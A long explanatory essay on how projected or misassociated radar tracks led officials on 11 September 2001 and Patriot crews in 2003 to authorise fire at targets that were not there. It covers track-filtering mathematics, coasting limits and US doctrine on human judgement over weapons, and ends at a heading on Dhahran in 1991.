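# Authorising lethal force on predicted or computer-generated tracks

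## What a displayed track is and who may order an engagement

People who order attacks on aircraft, missiles, vehicles or buildings seldom see the target. They see a symbol on a screen or hear someone read out a position over a telephone. The symbol or position comes from a track, which is a computer's running estimate of where one object is and how it is moving. Air defence has depended on tracks since the Second World War, because weapons reach further than anyone can see and a fast aircraft leaves only minutes to decide.

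People have given orders based on tracks that were wrong. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, found that on 11 September 2001 the US Vice President authorised fighters to engage United 93, a hijacked airliner, after it had crashed, because officials were following its projected path. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries fired at coalition aircraft after classifying them as attacking missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. In both cases a display showed a target, but no sensor was observing what people took that target to be.

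### From radar echo to symbol

A radar sends out a pulse that bounces off an airliner, and the delay of the echo gives the aircraft's distance. Controllers call this echo a primary return. It is the most direct evidence anyone on the ground will get that something is there, but it doesn't identify the aircraft or give its altitude. That information comes from the transponder, an onboard radio that answers a query from the ground with a code.

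Some information is lost before any track exists, so a blank area of a controller's screen is weak evidence that the sky there is empty. Controllers at the large US en-route centres work mainly from transponder signals and usually leave primary returns off their screens. When the hijackers of American 77 switched off its transponder at 8:56, government radar kept detecting the aircraft, but none of those returns appeared on the screens at Indianapolis for eight minutes and thirteen seconds. The 9/11 Commission staff attributed this to the way the software processed radar data and to poor coverage in the area. The controller searched along the flight's projected path and to the southwest, found nothing, and concluded that the aircraft was gone. It had turned east, and it flew towards Washington unnoticed for 36 minutes.

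Next the computer turns returns into a track. A rotating radar detects the aircraft only once per turn, and the computer has to fill the gaps. From the last position and speed it predicts where the next return should fall. It then looks for returns near that point and picks one as belonging to this track, a step called association. Finally it moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measurement. In the simplest version:

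new estimate = prediction + g × (measured position − prediction)

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the new return gets. If the prediction puts the aircraft 100 km away, the radar measures 100.4 km and g is 0.5, the new estimate is 100.2 km. If no return arrives, the new estimate is the prediction. The result is a projected track, which calculation alone moves forward. This is called coasting, and computers do it routinely for short periods because returns drop out for harmless reasons. "I got somebody who keeps coasting," a New York controller said on 11 September while helping to look for United 175, about two minutes before that aircraft hit the South Tower. The longer a track coasts, the larger its likely error. Unless the display marks coasting tracks, they look the same as tracks updated by radar.

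Military systems add identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, provided the computer attaches it to the right track. A missing answer is much weaker evidence, because the aircraft may be hostile or may be a friendly one with a faulty IFF set.

A system or an operator then gives the track a label, called its classification. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) divides classification into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and what the intent behind it is. Only the judgement of intent concerns the future, and no sensor measures intent directly.

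The label "hostile" can come from any of several methods, and the evidence behind it varies a good deal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine on air defence, separates positive identification from procedural identification. Positive identification rests on physical evidence or an authenticated report, such as a pilot's sighting, an IFF reply, or a radar contact that matches a secure voice report. Procedural identification rests on conduct. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. Operators may also extend one aircraft's label to others that seem to be flying in support of it, which the doctrine calls "guilt by association". Some systems, including Patriot and Aegis-equipped warships, can assign labels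 with no person involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept automatic labelling as a way to save time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians, or shield an enemy by mistake.

Other units mostly receive the track over a data link, a network for sharing tracks and positions. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* describes such links as a way to spread information already processed from radar, sonar, IFF, visual observation and other sources. On Link 16, the main NATO network, each unit regularly broadcasts its own position and identity, which helps to prevent friendly fire. For other objects, units send track reports with a quality score from 0 to 15. Each score stands for a range of positional accuracy, and zero marks a track that is not in real time. The score does not give the time of the last detection. A single track,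 shown as one symbol, may also represent a whole formation, with a number attached to show its size.

Engineers know how to send the missing details. The European format for air traffic tracks, listed by the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL (2025), has optional fields for the age of a track's last update and the age of its data. An extension, *Asterix expansion 062* (2023), can list the contributing sensors and what each one detected, with a code for "No detection". EMSA's *ASTERIX CAT062*, a table from the European Maritime Safety Agency, maps the format onto one for sharing maritime data. The target's size and orientation carry over, but the table has "No" beside both age fields, which apparently means that the ages are left out.

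The last step is often a spoken report, which leaves out almost all the information behind it. At 8:48 on 11 September a manager at New York Center told a teleconference "We're watching the airplane", meaning American 11, which had hit the North Tower about a minute earlier. At 9:21 an air traffic official in Boston told the military's Northeast Air Defense Sector that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. He assumed it was over New Jersey or further south. Because of that call, officers ordered fighters up from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to get between the capital and an aircraft that had already crashed. The 9/11 Commission staff never found the source of the report.

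### Four ways a target can lack current sensing

American 11 was a case of bad association, which is a different fault from projection or a wrong label. Someone attributed its crash to another aircraft, so American 11 was thought to be still flying.

A target can also come from a record of an earlier detection. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones would have to search for vehicles that supposedly belonged to the group. A target can also be identified from past behaviour instead of a record. Boston controllers guessed that Delta 1989 might be a hijack because it was a Boeing 767 on a transcontinental flight out of Logan Airport,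 like the two aircraft that had struck the World Trade Center. The military launched fighters from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it, but it had not been hijacked and its transponder was on throughout.

| How current sensing is missing | Example |
|---|---|
| The track is projected | Officials followed United 93 along a calculated path after it had crashed |
| The track or report is joined to the wrong object | Officials gave the tower crash to another aircraft and reported American 11 still in flight |
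| Software produces a false track or a wrong label | Patriot batteries in 2003 classified coalition aircraft as missiles |
| Someone infers the target from stored records or past behaviour | Drones hunt for tanks from a sighting 20 minutes old (hypothetical) |

When a track has a wrong association or a wrong label, a sensor may well be detecting a real object at that moment, but not the one the commander thinks it is. Although a fresh return corrects a stale projection, it does not correct the label on a coalition jet misidentified as a missile, and it may even make the error more convincing.

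Every track is partly a prediction, as the formula above shows, so a commander who refused to act on predictions could not act on any track. Raw returns can also be misleading. Birds, weather and stray reflections all produce echoes, and even a clear echo can come from the wrong object. At about 10:30 on 11 September, officials in the White House shelter heard of another hijacked aircraft five to ten miles out. The Vice President again gave authority to engage, but the aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter.

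It is more useful to ask when an object was last observed, who or what observed it, and whether anything independent agrees than to ask whether its track is "real". For the 9:21 report of American 11, the answers were poor. The last possible observation was 35 minutes old, nobody could name the report's source, and nothing independent supported it. The report was repeated in taped calls at several air traffic centres and in chat logs at three levels of the air defence command, but none of those entries added an observation. By contrast, when controllers at Dulles Airport found a fast eastbound echo at 9:32 and did not know what it was, controllers at Reagan Airport sent an unarmed military cargo aircraft to look. Its pilot identified a Boeing 757, which was American 77, minutes from the Pentagon.

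### Who may order the attack

A track on a screen does not by itself authorise anyone to fire on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the decision into separate powers. Identification authority allows a headquarters to label a track. Commit authority allows it to make a unit ready, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track and target. Engagement authority allows it to permit the attack. One headquarters may hold both commit and engagement authority, but it must still decide separately whether to engage. A commander may pass commit authority far down the chain and keep engagement authority, so that a junior headquarters does not widen a conflict by accident.

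In the United States, the authority to use force normally runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of the region or mission. Commanders can delegate engagement authority to the officer in charge of air defence in a theatre, and further down to regions and sectors. Where means of identification are limited, the U.S. Air Force expects that a ground radar and control centre may be the lowest tactical level with engagement authority.

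Whoever holds the authority works within rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue to fight. These rules set how certain an identification must be. The doctrine requires "combat identification", a characterisation of the object accurate enough to support an engagement decision, which is less than certainty. (A 2023 edition has replaced the 2017 one; the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records a one-word change to this definition.) The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a commander facing many aircraft and cruise missiles at once, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, may have to accept weaker identification and more risk of friendly fire so that none gets through.

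How much a label matters depends on the weapons control status, a standing instruction to air defence crews. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. An aircraft labelled "unknown" is therefore protected under "weapons tight" but not under "weapons free". Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* reports that an American counter-drone handbook treats AI as a tool for handling sensor data, not for deciding what to engage. That separation is hard to keep, because under "weapons free" a program that only assigns labels already makes much of the decision to engage.

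Writers on automated weapons use the term "loop" to describe a person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without further intervention once switched on. Just Security matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, and notes that the category depends on policy as well as engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but in practice an operator makes the final decision, according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive.

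American policy is set by the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, of January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. According to a summary by the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, those who authorise the use of such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. Britain's call for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "clear human responsibility", both reported by The Cove, an Australian Army website, are just as vague.

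The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum on military AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and the update was still pending in late July. The memorandum is part of a push that Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A Senate committee's draft defence bill, also from June, would write the "human judgment" phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

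None of these terms covers the age of the information the person saw. In the tank example, a human chose a "particular formation", the sort of target group the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack. The present definitions do not settle whether that choice still holds for a single tank that a drone finds under trees 20 minutes later. According to Just Security, the chain of human judgement has arguably broken by then.

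## United 93: authority given on a projected path

Vice President Dick Cheney first authorised fighters to engage United 93 between seven and twelve minutes after it crashed. Investigators could reconstruct those minutes closely because air traffic centres and the air defence sector taped their calls, and several people near Cheney took notes. Correct news of the crash and false news of an approaching airliner were passing through the same agency at the same time, but only the false news reached the room where Cheney was sitting.

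### The crash and the reports that followed

United 93, a Boeing 757, left Newark at 8:42, more than 40 minutes late. Hijackers seized it at 9:28, and by 9:34 word of a bomb threat had reached the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The transponder signal stopped at 9:41. Unlike the Indianapolis controller handling American 77, the Cleveland controller found the aircraft's primary return. He matched it with sightings from other pilots and followed the flight as it turned east and then south.

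At 9:46 the FAA's national Command Center, in Herndon, Virginia, told FAA headquarters that United 93 was 29 minutes from Washington. Three minutes later a Command Center manager asked whether to think about scrambling fighters. Someone at headquarters replied, "God, I don't know," and then said that everybody had just left the room. According to 9/11 Commission staff, nobody at FAA headquarters asked the military for help with the flight or told it what they knew. The passengers fought for control of the aircraft, and it crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03:11, 125 miles from Washington.

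The authorisation came after United 93 crashed, even if the crash was at 10:06:05, as a seismic study estimated. The 9/11 Commission rejected that time in the endnotes to its final report because the flight recorders, radar and air traffic tapes together establish the time of the crash to within a second. One of the study's authors conceded that the seismic data were not definitive.

Most of the times below come from the commission's staff. The times of calls between air traffic centres after the crash come from Miles Kara, who helped the commission reconstruct the morning and later re-examined the tapes in a series of online articles headed *9-11*.

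| Time | Air traffic control | White House and military |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A nearby pilot is watching United 93 fly erratically | The White House shelter starts to hear from the Secret Service of an aircraft heading for Washington |
| 10:03 | Cleveland reports that it has lost radar contact | The Pentagon's command centre learns of the hijacking from the White House |
| 10:06–10:10 | The Command Center gives FAA headquarters the last position, a report of black smoke, and coordinates | At 10:07 Cleveland's military liaison tells the air defence sector of the hijacking, unaware of the crash |
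| 10:10–10:15 | A private jet circles the crash site | An aide tells Cheney that the aircraft is 80 miles out, and he authorises engagement |
| 10:12–10:18 | At 10:15 Washington Center tells the air defence sector that United 93 is down | The aide says 60 miles, and Cheney authorises engagement again |

Commission staff and Kara differ on when the Command Center told headquarters that the aircraft had definitely crashed. The staff put it at 10:17, which is probably after both authorisations. Kara puts it at 10:13:20, which may be before either of them.

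The correct reports did not get beyond FAA headquarters. Jeff Griffith, the FAA's senior air traffic official there, had left the room at 9:49 to discuss United 93. The FAA's head, Jane Garvey, was in a secure video conference run from the White House, without the information her operations centre had. The 9/11 Commission found that the FAA did not join the military's separate conference call for the first 48 minutes. The official who joined at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

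The Pentagon also could not check the White House's information, because it had learned of the hijacking from the White House, which had heard from the Secret Service, which had heard from the FAA. At 10:07 a representative of NORAD, the command responsible for North American air defence, said on the conference call that NORAD had no indication of a hijacked aircraft heading for Washington. This was accurate only because nobody had told NORAD about United 93.

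### What the FAA was looking at

In June 2004 the 9/11 Commission's staff wrote that the Secret Service's operations centre and its FAA contact were following United 93 on a display of "its projected path, not its actual radar return". In its final report the following month, the Commission wrote only that the FAA "may have been" using such a display, and dropped the claim that the Secret Service was using it too. It still concluded that the Secret Service was relying on projections. The endnotes cite a single interview for the display, so the more cautious wording seems right.

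Kara identifies the display as a Traffic Situation Display, which the FAA used to manage air traffic flow nationwide. The Volpe Center's *Enhanced Traffic Management System (ETMS) Functional Description, Version 5.0* (1995) officially describes an earlier version of the system behind the display. The system combined airline schedules, filed flight plans and aircraft position messages. It computed flight times using wind data and forecast how many aircraft would reach each airport and sector, so that managers could prevent congestion. A traffic planner has good reason to keep a flight in the forecast when a few position messages go missing, but someone choosing a target needs the track to end after enough missed returns.

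The forecast for United 93 also contained a human guess, because Cleveland Center had entered a new flight plan with Washington National Airport as the destination. At 10:04:25, just after the crash, a caller who had heard from New York Center that the flight was "inbound to Washington National" asked the Command Center about it. Kara takes the call as confirmation that the new plan was in the display system. The projected flight continued along that plan until 10:28, when United 93 "landed", according to the airport's landing records. The time comes from Kara's article on the FAA's internal teleconference. *Chaos Theory*, another of his articles, describes an FAA caller watching the display and reporting the landing to the airport's approach controllers.

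This went well beyond ordinary coasting, because the system moved the aircraft's displayed position for 25 minutes towards a destination that someone had typed in. The destination was a good guess, since the hijackers were probably heading for Washington, but the screen showed a position based on that guess as if it were the aircraft's actual position.

Nobody has established who read that position out to the White House. Kara infers that it was Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head, who was on the telephone to Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta in the shelter, but there is evidence against this. The commission traced the reports to the Secret Service, and Belger told its staff that nobody with air traffic experience would use the display for precise data. The FAA did not record its headquarters lines that day, but a Herndon employee had left a recorded line open. Just before 10:15,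 it picked up a voice in the headquarters operations centre saying "number one is 93, it's 20 minutes outside of DC, go pass that". Kara argues that the 20-minute figure could only have come from the traffic display. The same operations centre had already received the smoke report and the coordinates.

### Testing the updates by arithmetic

Anyone in the shelter who had checked the distances for plausibility would have found little wrong. United 93 was 125 miles out at 10:03. To be 80 miles out between 10:10 and 10:15, it would have had to cover 45 miles in seven to twelve minutes:

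45 miles in 12 minutes = 225 mph

45 miles in 7 minutes = about 390 mph

The later report put the plane 60 miles out at some time between 10:12 and 10:18. To match that, it would have had to cover 65 miles in nine to fifteen minutes, at 260 to 430 mph, and an airliner can fly at any of these speeds. At a steady 375 mph, it would have been 81 miles out at 10:10 and 60 miles out between 10:13 and 10:14, which fits both reports.

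The timing was one clue that the reported position might be wrong. At 9:46 the Command Center told FAA headquarters that the flight was 29 minutes from Washington, so it should have arrived at about 10:15, but people in the shelter were then still hearing of an aircraft 60 to 80 miles away. However, a hijacker can slow down or change course, and the 9:46 estimate had not gone to Cheney.

Two reports a few minutes apart, with the distance falling, sound like two sightings. If both came from the same projection, the second added no evidence that the aircraft was still flying. According to the 9/11 Commission's endnotes, Cheney's chief of staff, Scooter Libby, wrote in his notes that the aircraft was "60 miles out, confirmed as hijack". Controllers and other pilots had heard the bomb threat, so the hijacking was well confirmed. Nobody had confirmed that the aircraft was still in the air, but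 someone hearing "confirmed" in a spoken report could easily think it applied to both.

### Who held the authority

Libby later said Cheney decided "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing". Joshua Bolten, the White House deputy chief of staff, recalled "a quiet moment" after the second authorisation. He then suggested that Cheney call President George W. Bush to confirm the order. Cheney called Bush at 10:18, and they spoke for two minutes.

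Bolten had reason to ask, because the Vice President has no place in the normal chain of command. Cheney said that Bush had already approved the principle in a call shortly after Cheney entered the shelter's conference room at about 9:58, and Bush remembered such a call. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and Cheney's military aide supported parts of the account, but nobody wrote the call down at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* reports that the commission's vice-chairman, Lee Hamilton, told reporters there was "no documentary evidence" for it. If the call took place, Cheney was passing on a presidential decision when he answered the aide. Otherwise, he had no presidential authority to pass on until the 10:18 call, and he had probably authorised lethal force twice by then.

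The 10:18 call settled who was giving the order to kill an airliner's passengers in order to save people on the ground (Germany's constitutional court later barred its own government from doing this). The call did not establish whether the aircraft was where the projection showed it, because Bush was aboard Air Force One and had no separate information about United 93.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld joined the discussion later, and at 10:39 he asked Cheney whether the order had reached the pilots. Cheney said that it had, and that he understood they had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". Both statements were wrong. By then, people in the shelter had heard that an aircraft was down in Pennsylvania and had wondered whether fighters had shot it down on Cheney's order.

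### American 11 and the helicopter

The traffic display also showed other aircraft in the wrong places. When American 11 turned south, controllers entered a new track for it but left the original flight plan to Los Angeles in the system. At about 9:28, some 40 minutes after it had hit the North Tower, the Command Center called Cleveland to ask whether it had American 11 on radar, apparently because a display showed the flight entering Cleveland's airspace. Cleveland checked and did not have it. A New York manager saw the same flight on another display, shown over the Atlantic south of Long Island on what an FAA official called a "coast track". Washington Center's operations manager saw American 77 still shown over Indiana, telephoned Indianapolis, and learned that the aircraft was lost and might have turned round.

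Kara does not blame these displays for the false report that sent the Langley fighters up. He and John Farmer, another member of the commission's staff, suspect that someone confused American 11 with the missing American 77. But checking a track could be easy. One call to the centre with the radar was enough to rule out the report of American 11 over Ohio. In United 93's case, the centre with the radar had already reported the loss without being asked.

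The Langley fighters never got between the phantom American 11 and Washington. Their launch order did not include the target's location or distance, and the pilots followed a standard departure plan that took them east over the ocean. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

The third authorisation, at about 10:30, concerned a real aircraft, the medical helicopter five to ten miles out. Cheney believed he had only a minute or two. At 10:33 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the conference call that "the Vice President's guidance was we need to take them out". According to the Los Angeles Times, the helicopter was on its way to the Pentagon.

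The projected track of United 93 may also have contributed to this alarm. Kara's notes from a Secret Service timeline include a 10:22 entry for an aircraft, "poss 757", five to ten miles from the White House. United 93 was a 757, and its projected track had it landing six minutes later at an airport close to the White House. The commission identified the helicopter from a White House log, which may well be right for the 10:30 report. People in the shelter may also have merged a projected airliner and a real helicopter into one threat.

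### From the shelter to the cockpit

The order changed as people passed it on. Between 10:14 and 10:19 a lieutenant colonel at the White House repeatedly told the Pentagon's command centre that fighters could engage if they could verify that the aircraft was hijacked. At 10:31 Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's continental region, had his staff message subordinates to intercept "tracks of interest" and shoot them down "if they do not respond". An airliner with a broken radio would meet the second condition but not the first.

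The Northeast Air Defense Sector first learned of any authority to shoot from that message. At 10:10 its mission crew commander had told the Langley fighters, by then over Washington, that they had "negative clearance to shoot". The new message meant the opposite, but the sector's commander did not pass it on because he was unsure of its ramifications. The mission crew commander and the weapons director, who controlled the fighters, did not relay it to the pilots because they did not know how pilots would, or should, act on it. The Langley pilots were told only to "ID type and tail", meaning to identify the type of aircraft and read its tail number.

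Confusion continued after the message. *FAA Awareness*, part of an audio history that the commission's staff drafted, describes pilots and controllers repeatedly asking the weapons director to clarify the rules. The staff labelled one recording from 10:51 "Currently at peace" and another from 11:03 "Cleared to engage". The second label is hard to reconcile with the commission's finding that the Langley pilots never received an engagement order, unless it refers to other fighters.

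Meanwhile, a separate order had reached fighter pilots from outside the military chain of command. Brigadier General David Wherley, who commanded the District of Columbia's Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland, had heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters, and he telephoned to ask. The agent who answered relayed instructions from a colleague on another line at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. The fighters were to protect the White House and "take out" any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this as "weapons free", by which he meant that the lead pilot would decide whether to shoot, and gave that instruction to the pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards.

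Two groups of fighters were over Washington under opposite rules. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about the Andrews aircraft, and the commission found no evidence that anyone at NORAD headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew of them that morning. The Pentagon did not circulate written rules of engagement until after 1 p.m., and Andrews received its copy by fax at 1:45.

### Safeguards and luck

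After United 93 crashed at 10:03, a missile could no longer have hit it but could have hit another aircraft near its projected position. One such aircraft was an unarmed military cargo plane, the same one that had identified American 77. Its crew saw the smoke from the crash from about 34 nautical miles to the southeast. Washington lies in roughly that direction, so the plane was some 85 miles from the capital, close to where the projection would put United 93 minutes later.

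It was turning north at the time because Cleveland's controllers wanted it clear of United 93's projected path. The projection was a sensible guide for that purpose, since a mistake would mean a detour of about 25 miles for the crew. A fighter pilot with an order to shoot whatever was 80 miles out would have needed much better evidence.

The instruction to identify type and tail was the strongest barrier between Cheney's order and a shot. It required a pilot to find an aircraft and look at it, which would have revealed both the empty position and the helicopter. But it stayed in force partly because officers hesitated, and the next officers to receive such a message might not. The White House's condition that someone verify the hijacking was weaker than it sounds, because the FAA would have correctly confirmed that hijackers had taken United 93. The condition would have helped only if pilots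 understood it to mean that they had to find the aircraft first.

The remaining protection was the delay in passing on the order, and that was luck. The order took between 16 and 21 minutes to get from Cheney's first answer to the air defence sector, and it would have taken just as long if an aircraft had really been approaching. The commission estimated that United 93, had it flown on, would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably before 10:23. To arrive at 10:13 it would have had to cover 125 miles in ten minutes, which is 750 mph, faster than a Boeing 757 can fly. Arriving at 10:23 implies about 375 mph, and that would still have been eight minutes before the sector received authority to shoot.

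NORAD officials maintained that they would have intercepted United 93. The commission doubted that, because in the 6 to 16 minutes after 10:07 they would have had to find the aircraft, obtain the order and get it to the pilots, who would then have had to authenticate it and intercept the aircraft. Nobody had told the pilots that they were guarding against hijacked airliners, and their leader thought of Russian cruise missiles when he saw the Pentagon burning.

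## Checking how old a track is

When a radar sweeps the sky every ten seconds, its tracks are up to ten seconds old between updates, and air defence works well enough with that delay. The projected track of United 93 was at least seven minutes old when it prompted the first authorisation. A track stops being a sound basis for an attack at some age between these two, and the mathematics of tracking gives a reasonable estimate of that age.

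As a track ages, its position becomes less certain and the object is less likely to still be there. A tracking filter calculates only the uncertainty in position. The probability that the object is still there needs a separate calculation, which many systems replace with a count of missed returns.

### How the position error grows

The standard tracking method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It follows the same cycle of prediction and update as the simple formula given earlier, but it also calculates the likely error of its estimate. That error grows with each prediction, because time has passed without new evidence, and shrinks with each new return. The filter works out a new weight g for each update, instead of using a fixed one, by comparing the likely error of the prediction with that of the radar.

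For motion along a single line, let x be the estimated position, v the velocity and t the seconds since the last estimate. P and V are the variances (the squares of the typical errors) of position and velocity, z is the radar's measurement and R is its variance. The prediction step is:

x′ = x + v t

P′ = P + V t² + q t³/3

The update step is:

g = P′ / (P′ + R)

new x = x′ + g (z − x′)

new P = (1 − g) P′

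A full filter also updates the velocity and uses matrices to handle three dimensions. It accounts for any correlation between the position and velocity errors, which the formula for P′ leaves out.

In that formula, P is the position error at the last return. V t² accounts for error in the velocity estimate, since an error of 5 m/s becomes 50 m in ten seconds. The last term allows for small random changes of speed, with q setting their strength. An earlier change has more time to move the aircraft off its predicted position, and adding up the squares of these displacements gives t³/3.

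Take a track with a position error of 100 m, a velocity error of 5 m/s and q = 1 m²/s³:

| Time without a return | P (m²) | V t² (m²) | q t³/3 (m²) | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10,000 | 2,500 | 333 | 113 m |
| 60 seconds | 10,000 | 90,000 | 72,000 | 415 m |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | 9,000,000 | 72,000,000 | 9 km |

After ten seconds, most of the error still comes from the initial radar measurements. After ten minutes, almost 90% of it comes from unobserved changes of speed, so a more accurate radar would hardly have helped. A new return reduces the position error immediately. If one arrives after 60 seconds from a radar with a 100 m error, its weight in the updated position, g, is about 0.95, and the typical error drops from 415 m to 97 m.

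The calculated error is valid only if the object's motion fits the model. Setting q to 1 allows the speed to drift by about 25 m/s over ten minutes, which suits an airliner in cruise but not one whose pilot turns round, as the hijacker of American 77 did. At 230 m/s, an aircraft that reversed course just after its last return would be 276 km from its predicted position ten minutes later, about thirty times the calculated error. Engineers can raise q to allow for hard manoeuvring, but with q at 100 the calculated error reaches 2.7 km after one minute.

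The formulas also assume that the object exists. They have no term for a crash, a landing, or a missile that has already hit something. If an aircraft crashes, the filter still produces a position for it and an error region around that position.

### The chance that anything is there

Missed detections are the evidence on existence. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a track represents a real aircraft, and that the radar detects a real aircraft on 90% of its sweeps. Now a sweep produces no return. Either the aircraft is there and the radar missed it, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, or there is no aircraft, which has a probability of 0.01. The chance that the aircraft exists is now:

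0.099 / (0.099 + 0.01) = 0.91

A second miss lowers the probability to about 50% and a third to 9%, because the odds start at 99 to 1 and each miss divides them by ten.

At ten seconds a sweep, three misses take half a minute. By then the position error in the earlier example has grown to only about 200 m. Someone judging the track by its error region would think it was reliable, even though there is probably nothing there.

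How much a miss counts depends on the detection rate. If the radar detects a real aircraft on only half its sweeps, each miss halves the odds that the aircraft exists. Three misses then leave a 93% chance that it exists, and it takes seven to bring the chance below half. Behind a mountain or outside radar coverage, the detection rate is zero and a miss is not evidence. This problem misled the Indianapolis controller who was looking for American 77. Misses also tend to come in runs, because whatever hides an aircraft on one sweep will often hide it on the next. The calculation above doesn't account for this, since it treats each miss as independent.

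A display fed only by projection receives no position messages, so it cannot count missed radar returns. It also cannot show whether a radar scanned for the aircraft without detecting it or did not scan at all. Controllers in Cleveland had the evidence that United 93 was gone, because they were watching for radar returns and none came.

A designer could still make such a display show less confidence in a track as time passes. Some trackers include a survival probability, the chance that an object present at one step is still present at the next. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) sets it at 0.98 in its example. If a step lasted ten seconds and no sensor provided any evidence either way, a track that began at 99% would fall below 50% in a little under six minutes. The 0.98 is a guess, and it is far too low for airliners, because few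 of them vanish in any given ten seconds, but even a crude guess would make the symbol fade as the track aged.

### Coasting limits and search gates

Almost all trackers use some threshold of confidence to decide when to drop a track, according to *From Target Tracking to Targeting Track* (2021), whose own method ends a track after more than four successive misses. *Joint Multitarget Detection and Tracking with mmWave Radar* (2024) describes a similar rule, in which the tracker extrapolates after each miss and declares the target gone after a set number in a row.

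Trackers that calculate existence can use two thresholds. In the 2025 example with the survival probability, a track counts as detected when its existence probability is above 0.5, but the software deletes it only below one in a million. With those thresholds, a track from the 90% radar above loses its detected status on the second miss and is deleted on the eighth. Between those misses, the computer keeps the track even though there is probably no object behind it. This is reasonable because keeping the track takes very little computing and helps the computer pick up the object again if it returns. *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023) describes a similar method for vehicles that an aircraft's radar loses on a road. The lost track becomes tentative, and the computer keeps predicting its position for a limited time in case the vehicle reappears. Keeping tentative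 tracks becomes dangerous when they look like any other track on the screen of someone with a weapon.

Many systems also let well-established tracks coast for longer. Navtech Radar's *Coasting Tracks*, a page from the radar maker's manual, explains that a new track may be a false alarm, while an older one is more likely to be genuine. A long history is evidence that an object was there, but only weak evidence that it still is. In the odds calculation, starting at 99.99% instead of 99% allows only two more misses before the chance that the object is still there falls to 9%. United 93 had been under observation for more than an hour when it crashed.

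Air traffic control displays extrapolate a lost aircraft's position only briefly. This coasting typically lasts for three missed updates, or about 15 to 30 seconds, according to Bolt Flight's *Lost Track Tool*, and an X on the symbol warns the controller that the position is extrapolated. The display then usually switches to the call sign and last known position, sometimes with the time of loss and last altitude. The symbol stops moving so that controllers can't mistake an extrapolation for the aircraft's actual progress.

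The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) bars American controllers from relying on coasted tracks to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and a later edition (FAA, 2025) keeps the ban. Controllers may start a coast track on purpose, for instance as a reminder that an aircraft is under their control, but only after entering a departure message or progress report that matches the aircraft's current position. They must switch to radar tracking as soon as practical. The 2014 edition also required the starting point to agree with the flight plan, normally to within three minutes and 15 miles. It would be odd to set a lower standard for firing on a track than for keeping aircraft apart.

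While a track coasts, the computer searches for new returns inside a gate, an area around the predicted position. Designers commonly make the gate a few times as wide as the combined error of the prediction and the radar. Based on the figures in the table, and ignoring the radar's own error, a gate that extends three typical errors either side of the prediction reaches about 340 m each way after ten seconds and 27 km after ten minutes. If the error grows equally in both directions, the gate's area has increased more than 6,000 times, and many unrelated objects may be inside it. A return inside a small gate is good evidence that the same object is still flying, but a return inside a gate 54 km across may come from another aircraft. The tracker in *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) therefore weighs each return in the gate against the density of clutter there before it raises or lowers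 the estimated chance that the track exists.

Data links add their own delay. If a position report takes four seconds to cross a network, an airliner flying at 230 m/s has moved about 900 m by the time it arrives. The receiving computer can correct for this if the message includes the time of the measurement. If the computer uses the time of arrival instead, it places the aircraft too far back and draws the error region too small. Relaying can also hide a much longer gap since the last detection. A unit that is coasting a track may keep sending reports at the usual rate, and another unit that counts messages as detections will record no misses.

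### Dhahran, 1991

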